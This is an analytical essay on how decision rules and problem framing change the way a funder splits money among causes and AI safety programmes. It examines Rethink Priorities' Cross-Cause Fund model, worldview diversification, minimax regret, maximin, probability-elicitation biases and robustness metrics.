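The worked examples Rethink Priorities published with the model separate the different reasons for spreading money. They use data from March 2026 and simplified worldviews, so the results are not the fund's actual allocation. The neutral worldview below counts the far future and gives animals no weight. The sceptical worldview is the same, except that it discounts the most optimistic results.

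| Budget | Worldviews | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Neutral | None needed | Biosecurity 100% |
| $100 million | Neutral | None needed | Biosecurity 60%, nuclear 40% |
| $10 million | Sceptical | None needed | GiveWell 100% |
| $10 million | 80% sceptical, 20% neutral | Credence-weighted | GiveWell 80%, biosecurity 20% |
| $10 million | 80% sceptical, 20% neutral | Expected choiceworthiness | Biosecurity 100% |
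| $100 million | 30% sceptical, 70% neutral | Credence-weighted | Biosecurity 40%, nuclear 30%, GiveWell 30% |

Diminishing returns split the money when the budget rises from $10 million to $100 million, but only between two funds with nearly equal scores. Scepticism alone moves the whole budget from biosecurity to GiveWell instead of spreading it.

The money goes to different causes when worldviews disagree and the method guarantees each worldview a share. In another example, a worldview that values animals has a credence of 40%, and 40% of the money goes to animal welfare. Without that guarantee, the money may all go to one cause even when worldviews disagree. Under the neutral worldview, biosecurity scores about 10³¹ because preventing extinction could allow a vast number of future people to live. Even when weighted by a 20% credence, that score is far larger than GiveWell's 20,000.

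Rethink Priorities argued at the launch that humility about facts and values favours diversification. But its own examples show that a donor can be quite unsure which worldview is right and still give everything to one fund, depending on how the donor combines the views.

The AI fund receives nothing in any of these examples. Under the neutral worldview, it scores only a tenth as high as the biosecurity fund, so it would get money only after grants to the biosecurity and nuclear funds had reduced the value of another dollar there to about a tenth.

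### Aversion to harm

Under some worldviews, catastrophic-risk work gets less money because it might backfire. Suppose a grant has a 1% chance of doing 1,000 units of good, a 9% chance of doing 50 units of harm, and a 90% chance of changing nothing. Its expected value is 10 − 4.5 = 5.5. A funder who counted harm 2.5 times as heavily as good would score it at 10 − 11.25 = −1.25 and reject it.

Discounting the most optimistic results can have the same effect. In the sceptical profile, results count in full up to the 97.5th percentile, then their weight falls to 1% at the 99th and to zero at the 99.9th. All of this grant's success lies in the top 1% of results, so almost none of it counts and the score drops to about −4.6.

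| Fund | Neutral score | Sceptical score |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

GiveWell loses only about 1% of its score, because its best results are close to its typical ones. The scores of all three catastrophic-risk funds become negative, and the AI fund's score is about 50 times worse than the other two. Under a worldview with this profile, AI safety gets no funding at any budget, however fast the returns elsewhere diminish.

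Rethink Priorities admits that the cutoff at the 97.5th percentile is a judgement call, and a different cutoff would have changed the results. The profile also applies to the change a donation makes rather than to the state of the world, a distinction Greaves and colleagues drew. A funder who wanted above all to avoid extinction might give more to this work, provided it reduced the risk on balance.

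The model also accounts for harm unevenly. It includes the chance that catastrophic-risk work raises the risk of extinction, but leaves out most side effects of other work. One reader asked about ants and termites, because campaigns for cage-free hens change the demand for feed crops and therefore the number of animals living in the soil. Nobody knows whether this effect is good or bad, and a harm-averse donor who counted it might prefer to do nothing. The team replied that it had no framework for comparing such effects across all the funds. That is a reasonable limit for a first version, but it means some funds look safer than others partly because researchers have modelled fewer of the ways they could cause harm.

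### Risk, ambiguity and hedging

Risk aversion can be a reason to spread funding if one programme does well where another fails. The Cross-Cause Fund's model can't account for this benefit, because it applies each risk profile to one recipient at a time. In the running example, the worst payoff is 1 for alignment research and 2 for misuse defence. A cautious funder who scored them separately would give everything to misuse defence and be sure of only 2, whereas the maximin split guarantees 4. Risk aversion in the model therefore changes which fund a worldview ranks first, but any spreading across funds must have another cause.

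Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options with known probabilities. A common version works like the worst-case rule in the energy studies. If the probability of misalignment could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, this rule gives alignment research a quarter of the budget, a split worth 4 at every probability in the range. If the range is 40% to 80%, the rule gives alignment research the whole budget, as minimax regret does, because the entire range is above one-third.

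The launch version of the model treated distrust of extreme estimates as one of the risk profiles. By November 2026 Rethink Priorities had given it a separate setting, so donors can now choose how far to trust the estimates independently of how much risk they accept. The revised model also separates the chance that an animal's welfare matters at all from how much it matters if it does, because a 50% chance of helping a creature that can suffer is riskier than a certain benefit half the size.

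### The far future and the AI discount

The catastrophic-risk scores come almost entirely from benefits more than 500 years away, which the researchers put at around 10³² human life-years. Giving those benefits a weight of one in a trillion trillion would still leave about 100 million life-years, thousands of times GiveWell's score. Other causes can compete on expected value only if the weight is zero or extremely close to it.

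Five of the launch version's 14 worldviews, with 30% of the credence, gave zero weight to effects beyond 100 years. The team calls them "clueless" worldviews because they reflect doubt that anyone can tell whether those effects will be good or bad. AI safety, which could save people alive today, could still receive funding under them, but they leave out the huge far-future benefits that otherwise favour catastrophic-risk work. The credence-weighted method would allocate 30% of the budget according to these worldviews.

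The estimates also assume that the present is unusually dangerous and that extinction risk will later fall. If the risk stays high, preventing one catastrophe is worth much less, because another may soon follow. The team chose this assumption partly to keep the calculation manageable and partly because many people in the field hold it, and acknowledges that it could be wrong.

The launch version also discounted every recipient except the AI fund by 40%, in case AI caused a catastrophe or made their work irrelevant. Marcus Davis, who heads Rethink Priorities, based this figure on his own judgement and informal conversations with several people, including some at AI companies. One reader thought that giving 46% to animal welfare was too much when AI was advancing so fast. Davis replied that raising the discount to 90% would send little more money to AI and would reduce the total for catastrophic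 risks, probably because the discount also applies to biosecurity and nuclear work.

The scores above help to explain this. Under the sceptical worldview, a 90% discount still leaves GiveWell with a score of about 2,000, while the AI fund's score is negative. Under the neutral worldview, the same discount cuts biosecurity's score to 1.12 × 10³⁰, still just ahead of the AI fund's 1.10 × 10³⁰. A slightly larger discount would start to move money to AI, but only from worldviews like this one. The discount tests one objection to the split but not the more important assumptions. The result might be quite different if the AI fund's score were ten times higher, or if its work counted as harmful on balance under fewer worldviews.

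In May, Rethink Priorities promised to publish a detailed sensitivity analysis soon, and in mid-November it was still preparing one. It has said that beliefs about animals, risk and the far future matter at least as much as cost-effectiveness, but has published no figures showing how much each one changes the split. Donors can test their own assumptions with the Donor Compass, a public version of the model.

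The model now has six aggregation methods instead of nine, and a separate multiplier for each fund has replaced the uniform AI discount. A multiplier above 1 means AI is expected to make a fund's work more effective, for example by speeding up research.

### Worldview diversification

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, defended an earlier form of this idea, called worldview diversification, in 2016. A foundation following it puts substantial resources behind each worldview it finds plausible, not only its favourite.

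Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for diversifying. Diversification can maximise expected value under some assumptions, and it clearly can when returns diminish within each worldview's causes. It also requires staff who understand many causes, which helps the foundation change direction if its best guess changes. Diversification also gives the foundation more influence on how people think about philanthropy. The last reason is fairness. Open Philanthropy thought that if people with different values had to agree on principles before knowing which of them would control a fortune, they would probably agree that whoever received it should spend some of it on the others' priorities.

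The main objection is that fixed shares can miss an allocation that is better under every worldview. In the running example, suppose one adviser controls 60% of the budget and is certain that the danger is misalignment, while another controls 40% and is certain that it is misuse. Each funds the programme specialised in that danger, for a payoff of 6.8 in scenario M and 2.6 in scenario U. If both had funded the third programme discussed earlier, the payoffs would have been 8 and 3, which both advisers prefer. Neither would choose it alone, because each believes a dollar does more good in the specialised programme.

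Fixed yearly shares also prevent trades over time. Under a worldview focused on AI, it might be worth giving up money in ten years to have more now, and under a worldview with slower opportunities, the other side of that trade might be worth taking.

Bargaining methods can find such agreements. Nash bargaining, which Rethink Priorities includes, chooses the allocation with the largest product of the advisers' gains over what they would get without a deal. If they would have separate 60% and 40% budgets without a deal, Nash bargaining puts everything into the third programme, whether their bargaining weights are equal or 60% and 40%. Respecting several worldviews can therefore lead to concentration if one option is a good compromise.

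Open Philanthropy's fairness argument applies to differences in values, and Open Philanthropy explicitly excluded disagreements that perfect information would settle. Disagreements about threat models are mostly of this excluded kind. An alignment researcher and a misuse expert may want to prevent the same deaths and disagree only about what will cause them. A funder can then measure both experts' payoffs in the same unit and average them, so giving each expert a share of the budget needs a justification other than fairness. The fairness case for dividing money between AI safety and animal welfare is therefore stronger than the one for dividing it between two kinds of AI safety research.

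### Who chooses the worldviews

Nick Laing, a reader who praised the project, objected two days after the launch that the researchers' backgrounds leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks. He had asked the AI model Claude to rank their interests based on their published work. Half appeared to have been strong advocates for animal welfare, and none seemed to have a special interest in global health. He thought this mattered because the project's model depends on so many subjective decisions.

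Davis replied that the people on Laing's list were not the main contributors. He said the project's leader had started out in global health research and specialists in all three areas had given feedback. The team had published its inputs, so he asked critics to point to the particular ones that were wrong. Laing answered that he was questioning the process, and that excellent researchers with different starting points can reach opposite conclusions, as the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Milton Friedman often did. Davis agreed that the comparison was useful and wished other groups would build rival models.

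Publishing the inputs lets a donor who thinks a moral weight is too high change it and see what happens, but it helps less when the model leaves something out. The model omitted one reader's preferred ethical theory, on which people have several basic duties that can conflict, and the reader thought its 60% credence in consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, was far too high. Another reader pointed out that the Donor Compass quiz had no option between giving animals no weight and giving a shrimp 0.1% of a human's capacity for welfare, although some people's best guesses are much lower than 0.1%. The team referred such donors to the advanced version, where they can enter their own values.

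Rethink Priorities discloses that it has received grants from organisations that run at least five of the eight recipient funds, and says that they had no part in its decisions. A more basic problem would remain even if every researcher were impartial. Under the credence-weighted method, a worldview's credence is its share of the budget, so the people who list the worldviews and assign the credences decide much of the allocation. Their choices can tilt it, just as a funder's choice of scenarios can.

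## How the framing of the problem changes each rule's answer

The Cross-Cause Fund's split depends partly on which worldviews its researchers chose to list, and the simpler decision rules depend on similar choices. Before applying any of them, the funder in the running example has to decide which programmes to compare, how finely to divide the future into scenarios, how to measure a payoff and whose spending to count. Each of these decisions can change how the funder divides its money, even if nothing about AI has changed.

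### A programme that the funder rejects

Suppose the funder can fund only one programme. Under minimax regret, it picks alignment research (A), whose largest regret is 4, over misuse defence (B), whose largest regret is 8. Then it receives a proposal for programme E, perhaps a huge stockpile of vaccines against engineered diseases, which would yield 14 in scenario U and nothing in scenario M.

| | Regret in M | Regret in U | Largest regret |
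|---|---|---|---|
| A (alignment research) | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| B (misuse defence) | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| E (vaccine stockpile) | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Adding E switches the funder's choice from A to B, even though the funder rejects E and the payoffs of A and B are the same as before. If the funder compared the programmes in pairs, it would prefer A to B, E to B and E to A, so it picks B from the three despite preferring each of the others to B in a pair. No probability of M would give B the highest expected value, because B beats A only if that probability is below 1/3 and beats E only if it is above 9/11. At the 60% best guess, A has the highest expected value with or without E on the list.

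The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to this behaviour in 1954, in a passage reprinted in Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019). He felt that an undesirable option "should not have an influence on the choice among the remaining strategies". Milnor included the same condition among his axioms and called it row adjunction, because adding a row to the payoff table should not change the ranking of the other rows. Economists usually call it the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

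The condition matters in practice because applicants can exploit a rule that violates it. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, prove that if an option is strictly the best in some scenario, adding a suitably designed option can make it the minimax-regret choice. The result applies to B, which is the better of the original two options in U. If the misuse team submits a second proposal that does nothing in M, and claims a payoff between 9 and 15 for it in U, the funder chooses B, the team's modest proposal. Below 9 the funder stays with A, and above 15 it picks the extravagant proposal. Anderson and Zachary note that measuring regret against the median option, instead of the best one, makes extreme claims less influential. That doesn't help here because there are so few options, and adding E would still switch the choice to B.

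Defenders of the rule reply that regret should depend on what was available, since a funder that could have bought the stockpile and didn't has lost more in U than one that never had the chance. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that axioms of this kind can't settle the matter without the context of the decision. Manski replies that the effect on welfare is what counts, and that breaking the condition doesn't lead a planner to choose a dominated option. B isn't dominated, because it does better than A in U and better than E in M. But that doesn't explain why the stockpile is a reason to prefer B to A, when B does the same amount of good as before. If the funder learns from E that it had underestimated the stakes in U, it should correct the payoffs directly.

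Anderson and Zachary also show that any rule that minimises a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets and ignores irrelevant options is expected value under some set of probabilities. A funder can, however, keep a weaker condition, which the economist Jörg Stoye used in his axioms for minimax regret and which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) still uses in place of Chernoff's. Under this condition, a new option can make the funder switch from one existing option to another only if its claimed payoff beats all of theirs in at least one scenario.

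Dividing the budget reduces the problem. Putting a fifth into A and the rest into E yields the same as B in M (2) and more in U (11.4 rather than 5), so B drops out. Minimax regret then gives A 43% and E 57%. Adding a weaker option can still change the split, even if that option receives nothing. If E yielded only 5.5 in U, it would get no money, but A's share would be 62.5%, down from 66.7% without E.

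The answer can also depend on whether the funder judges its grants together or one at a time. In an example from Anderson and Zachary, each of two identical projects costs 3 in one scenario and avoids a loss of 4 in another. Judged alone, each should go ahead, because the largest regret is 3 if the planner proceeds and 4 if not. Judged together, the largest regret is 8 for doing neither, 6 for doing both and 4 for doing just one, so the planner does one. National Grid faced this choice in its annual review of Britain's electricity network, which included an analysis of this kind, and a foundation whose staff score every application separately would face it too.

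### Dividing a scenario

The payoff of 5 for misuse defence (programme B) in scenario U might be an average of two different cases. Perhaps misuse defence would yield 9 if criminals attack in ways that defenders can block and 1 if they don't, while alignment research yields 1 in both cases. When the funder lists the cases separately, the largest advantage of misuse defence rises from 4 to 8. That equals the largest advantage of alignment research, so an even split of the money minimises the maximum regret.

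A funder might instead divide U by type of attack, into biological weapons, cyberattacks and mass manipulation, without changing any payoffs. Such a division doesn't affect the answers from minimax regret and maximin, but it can change the answer from the equal-probability rule. With four scenarios instead of two, A averages (10 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3.25 and B averages (2 + 5 + 5 + 5)/4 = 4.25, so the whole budget moves from A to B.

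| Share of budget to A | M and U | U divided into 9 and 1 | U divided into three identical cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, M at 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal probabilities | 1 | any share | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Maximin | 1/4 | any share | 1/4 |
| Satisficing, threshold 3 | 1/8 to 1/2 | none passes everywhere | 1/8 to 1/2 |

The expected-value row assumes that the cases within U are equally likely. Maximin can't rank the plans in the middle column, because the worst payoff is 1 whatever the funder does. Robust satisficing counts the scenarios where a plan passes, so it is as sensitive to duplicates as the equal-probability rule. At a threshold of 5, funding only A and funding only B each pass in one of the two original scenarios, but when U is listed three times, funding only B passes in three of the four.

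How much a planner rules out can matter more than how they divide the list. *Econometrics For Decision Making* reworks a study of juvenile offenders in Utah. Judges confined 11% of them. Within two years, 23% of those confined and 41% of the rest had committed no new offence. If the judges had sentenced offenders at random, these figures would support confining nobody. But judges presumably choose whom to confine, so each group might have done far better or worse under the other sentence. When Manski rules out none of these possibilities, the largest regret is 0.45 for confining everyone and 0.55 for confining no one, so minimax regret recommends confinement.

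That result comes largely from ignorance. The judges had confined so few offenders that the records say almost nothing about what confinement would do to the rest, and minimax regret takes seriously the chance that it would work for all of them. A safety funder that admits every scenario it can't rule out will tend, in the same way, to favour research that hardly anyone has tried. (By Manski's formula, a planner who could confine 55% of offenders and release the others would cut the largest regret to 0.25, so a ban on splitting is another piece of framing with a price.)

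Adding more scenarios doesn't necessarily make the answer less arbitrary. Anderson and Zachary prove that when a planner can vary *n* quantities freely, and costs behave regularly, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the minimax choice. With two programmes, the planner sets only one share, so at most two scenarios determine the split, even if the analyst has simulated ten thousand. Planners often adopt minimax regret to avoid arbitrary probabilities, but Anderson and Zachary argue that in many cases they end up with an equally arbitrary choice of a very few scenarios.

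Their remedy is to group extreme scenarios around a core one and limit how likely each extreme can be. Suppose the funder keeps U as the core scenario, adds an extreme version in which misuse defence yields 9, and assumes only that the extreme version is no likelier than the core. The worst average regret within that group is then 6*a*, halfway between 4*a* and 8*a*. Setting this equal to the regret in M, 8(1 − *a*), gives alignment research 57% of the budget. Without the limit it would get 50%, so this weak assumption about likelihood removes more than a third of the extreme scenario's effect.

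Critics have usually treated sensitivity to duplicate scenarios as a fatal flaw of the equal-probability rule. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, argues that every plausible rule for choosing without probabilities has it. His proof uses three options. The first pays 2 in one scenario and 1 in another, and the second pays 1 and 2. A chooser with no probabilities should be indifferent between them. If duplicates don't matter, splitting the second scenario in two keeps them equal, so (2, 1, 1) is as good as (1, 2, 2). The third option pays (2, 2, 1). It has the same payoffs as (1, 2, 2) in a different order, so it should be as good as (1, 2, 2), and therefore as good as (2, 1, 1). But it should also be better than (2, 1, 1), because it pays more in one scenario and never pays less.

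Duplicate scenarios don't affect minimax regret or maximin, but both rules can fail to rank an option above one it dominates, and rejected options can affect how minimax regret ranks the rest. Gustafsson considers whether a principle could determine the right list of scenarios, such as treating two scenarios as distinct whenever some possible act would turn out differently in each, but thinks this would probably make the number of scenarios enormous. A funder with even a rough probability for M is in a better position. If it assigns 60% to M before dividing U into types of misuse, those types share the remaining 40%, however many it lists.

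### The scale, the zero point and the threshold

Measured as a fraction of the best available payoff, regret gives alignment research half the budget instead of two-thirds, as the first section showed. The two measures part company further when the stakes change. Suppose a misuse catastrophe would be ten times as bad as the funder thought, so that every payoff in U is ten times as large. Regret measured as a difference becomes 40*a* in U, and alignment research's share drops to 1/6. Fractions don't change when every payoff in a scenario grows by the same factor, so relative regret still recommends an even split. A funder that believes some catastrophes are much worse than others should avoid it. (Gan's warning that hazard and probability could rank rules differently is another case of an answer that depends on the scale.)

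Maximin also depends on the zero point. Suppose people outside AI safety, such as public-health agencies, are already doing 5 units of good in scenario U. If the funder counts all the good done instead of only what its own money adds, every payoff in U rises by 5. The maximin split then satisfies 2 + 8*a* = 10 − 4*a*, and alignment research's share rises from 1/4 to 2/3. Regrets stay the same, because the 5 units cancel when the funder subtracts one payoff from another. Anderson and Zachary regard this as an advantage of regret for planners. For instance, the cost of building a hydrogen network could dominate a maximin decision about power stations, even though the decision doesn't affect that cost.

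With the extra 5 units, maximin and minimax regret recommend the same split because the best achievable result is now 10 in both scenarios. Manski points out that the two rules agree when the best achievable result is the same in every scenario.

A satisficer's answer depends mostly on the threshold. Above 4, no split passes in both scenarios, and above 5, no plan can pass in U. At 10, the only plan that passes in either scenario is the boldest one, which gives everything to A, so raising the threshold far enough leads a funder to that plan.

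### Whose money counts

So far the funder has treated its own budget as the whole problem. Suppose instead that the field has 100 units to spend, and that other funders have already put 80 into alignment research and 10 into misuse defence. If the funder applies minimax regret to its own 10 units, it gives two-thirds of them to alignment research. The others' spending adds the same amount to every payoff in a given scenario, so it cancels out of the regrets. If the funder aims for the split that minimax regret recommends for the whole field, alignment research should have 67 units. It already has 80, so the funder gives all 10 of its units to misuse defence.

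Both calculations are correct. Aiming at the field's ideal split makes sense if all the funders want the same things and the funder cares about their combined result. However, it measures regret against a division of 100 units that the funder cannot bring about, which is hard to reconcile with the defence that regret should depend on what was available. It also requires coordination. Three funders with 10 units each could bring alignment research down to exactly two-thirds of the total by giving everything to misuse defence, but a fourth acting on the same figures would push its share below that.

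With linear returns, expected value gives all 10 units to A wherever the funder draws the boundary. With diminishing returns, others' spending matters to expected value too, as the earlier case of a field with $96 million in A and $4 million in B showed. The right boundary is then a question of fact, because the next dollar achieves less in a crowded programme no matter who paid for the earlier ones. Under minimax regret with linear returns, facts about the programmes don't determine the right boundary, so the funder has to choose one. The Cross-Cause Fund does this by describing its donors as parts of one "megadonor".

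### Expected value and the list of threats

Most of these changes left expected value's answer the same, but only because the probability of M stayed at 60%. Someone has to estimate that probability, and the way a funder asks for it can change the estimate. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) examined a common method in which an analyst lists non-overlapping events that cover every possibility and asks for the probability of each. They found that the estimates lean systematically towards equal probabilities for whatever events are listed. They suggest that people typically start with equal probabilities and then adjust too little for what they know.

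*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, a later study of ways to reduce the bias, describes a stated probability as a weighted mixture of the support a person sees for an event and a prior belief of this kind. We can use this to estimate the effect on a safety budget. Suppose an adviser would put misalignment at 60% on full reflection, but equal shares make up half of every stated answer. The last column uses the square-root returns from earlier, under which 60% would give alignment research 80% of the money.

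| Threats on the list | Equal share for misalignment | Stated probability of misalignment | Budget share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, misuse | 50% | 55% | 76% |
| Misalignment, three kinds of misuse | 25% | 42.5% | 63% |
| Three kinds of misalignment, misuse | 75% | 67.5% | 85% |

The adviser knows the same things in every row, yet whoever writes the questionnaire can move more than a fifth of the budget by choosing which danger to describe in detail. The half weight is invented, and people who think about AI risk professionally may well adjust more than that. With linear returns, the allocation would be the same in every row because all three stated probabilities are above one-third. But an adviser whose considered view was nearer 40% could easily state a probability above or below one-third, depending on the framing.

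Lists of AI threats seem particularly prone to this bias, because threats have no natural unit for counting. "Misuse" and "loss of control" can each be listed as one item or a dozen. The finding applies to a funder that asks which threat model is the right one, as the funder in the running example does. It doesn't carry over directly to surveys like MIT's, whose experts rate risks that could all occur, so the ratings needn't add up to 100%.

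How options are grouped can influence a budget even when nobody states a probability. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* that grouping affected how people divided money among beneficiaries. A board that starts from equal shares would give alignment research half the budget if its agenda listed two programmes, alignment research and misuse defence, and a quarter if the agenda divided misuse defence into three. Either split would look like prudent diversification. The effect was weaker among people with more experience distinguishing the options and among those with stronger preferences, so a specialist board is probably less susceptible than a panel of generalists.

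### Why robustness measures disagree

Engineers who plan for floods and droughts have compared many more rules than this, on real data. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) breaks each rule into three steps. The analyst first decides what to record in each scenario: the raw result, the regret, or whether the plan passed. The analyst then chooses which scenarios count, such as the worst one or all of them, and finally combines the recorded values into one score, for example by averaging them or measuring how much they vary. Maximin and minimax regret differ only in the first step.

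McPhail and colleagues then scored existing sets of plans under ten rules. The sets contained 72 ways to expand the water supply of southern Adelaide, 19 policies for releasing water from Lake Como in Italy, and 11 flood protection plans for a simplified model of a Dutch river. The number of scenarios ranged from 28 for the lake to 3,000 for the river. For every pair of plans, they checked whether two rules agreed on which was better.

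| Pairs of plans ranked the same way | Adelaide, water supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Dutch river, damage | Dutch river, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Maximin and equal probabilities | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Minimax regret and equal probabilities | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |

The rules agree much more often than they do in the running example. They are likely to agree when one plan beats another in nearly every scenario. Programmes A and B are unusual because each is clearly better in one scenario, but a funder should expect this of research aimed at different threats.

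Many of the Adelaide plans failed completely in their worst scenario, so maximin ranked them as equal, just as it rated every split equally once the funder added a case in which no split could yield more than 1. A tie under one rule and a preference under the other doesn't count as agreement, so the 46% reflects these ties as well as real conflict between the rules. Maximin would also produce ties for a safety funder that included a scenario in which no research helps.

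The largest disagreements came from the last of the three steps. Rules that average results or take a single value mostly agreed with each other, but a rule that scored plans by the shape of the distribution of their results agreed with the others on as few as 8% of pairs in Adelaide. *How robust is a robust policy?*, which compared five measures on European energy policy, recommends using more than one measure and keeping the average result separate from the variation around it. A safety funder following this advice would separately report what a plan achieves on average and how much that differs between threat models.

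### Checks a funder can run

A funder will find it easiest to settle the boundary of the problem, the payoff scale and any threshold before anyone has seen which programme these choices favour. It can write down whether it is dividing its own budget or trying to correct the field's, what one unit of payoff means, and why a result below the threshold would be unacceptable. If it can't give a reason for the threshold, it should try several.

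The funder can test the list of options by removing each rejected proposal whose claimed payoff is the best in some scenario and running the rule again. It doesn't need to remove the others. If removing the vaccine stockpile switches the choice back to A, the funder should find out whether it could really buy the stockpile and whether the claimed payoff of 14 is credible. It can also compare the results of scoring all the grants together and one at a time.

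It helps to find the few scenarios that determine the answer. In the two-programme example, these are the ones in which alignment research and misuse defence each have their largest lead. Experts' time is better used estimating the size of those two leads than adding more scenarios. The funder can then split each of these two scenarios into a good case and a bad case, and merge any scenarios that differ only in name, to see how much the funding shares change.

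Probabilities need a test of their own, because an adviser can't feel the pull of the list. The funder can give similar groups of advisers different lists. If the group that sees three kinds of misuse puts misalignment at 42.5% on average, and the group that sees three kinds of misalignment puts it at 67.5%, the gap is 25 points. Equal shares alone would have produced a gap of 50 points (25% against 75%), so they make up about half of each answer. Removing that half from either figure gives the considered view:

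(42.5% − 0.5 × 25%)/0.5 = 60%.

The correction assumes the mixture is the same for everyone, and magnifies random differences between the groups. With only a few advisers, the funder would do better to treat 42.5% and 67.5% as the ends of a range and check whether its decision changes within it.
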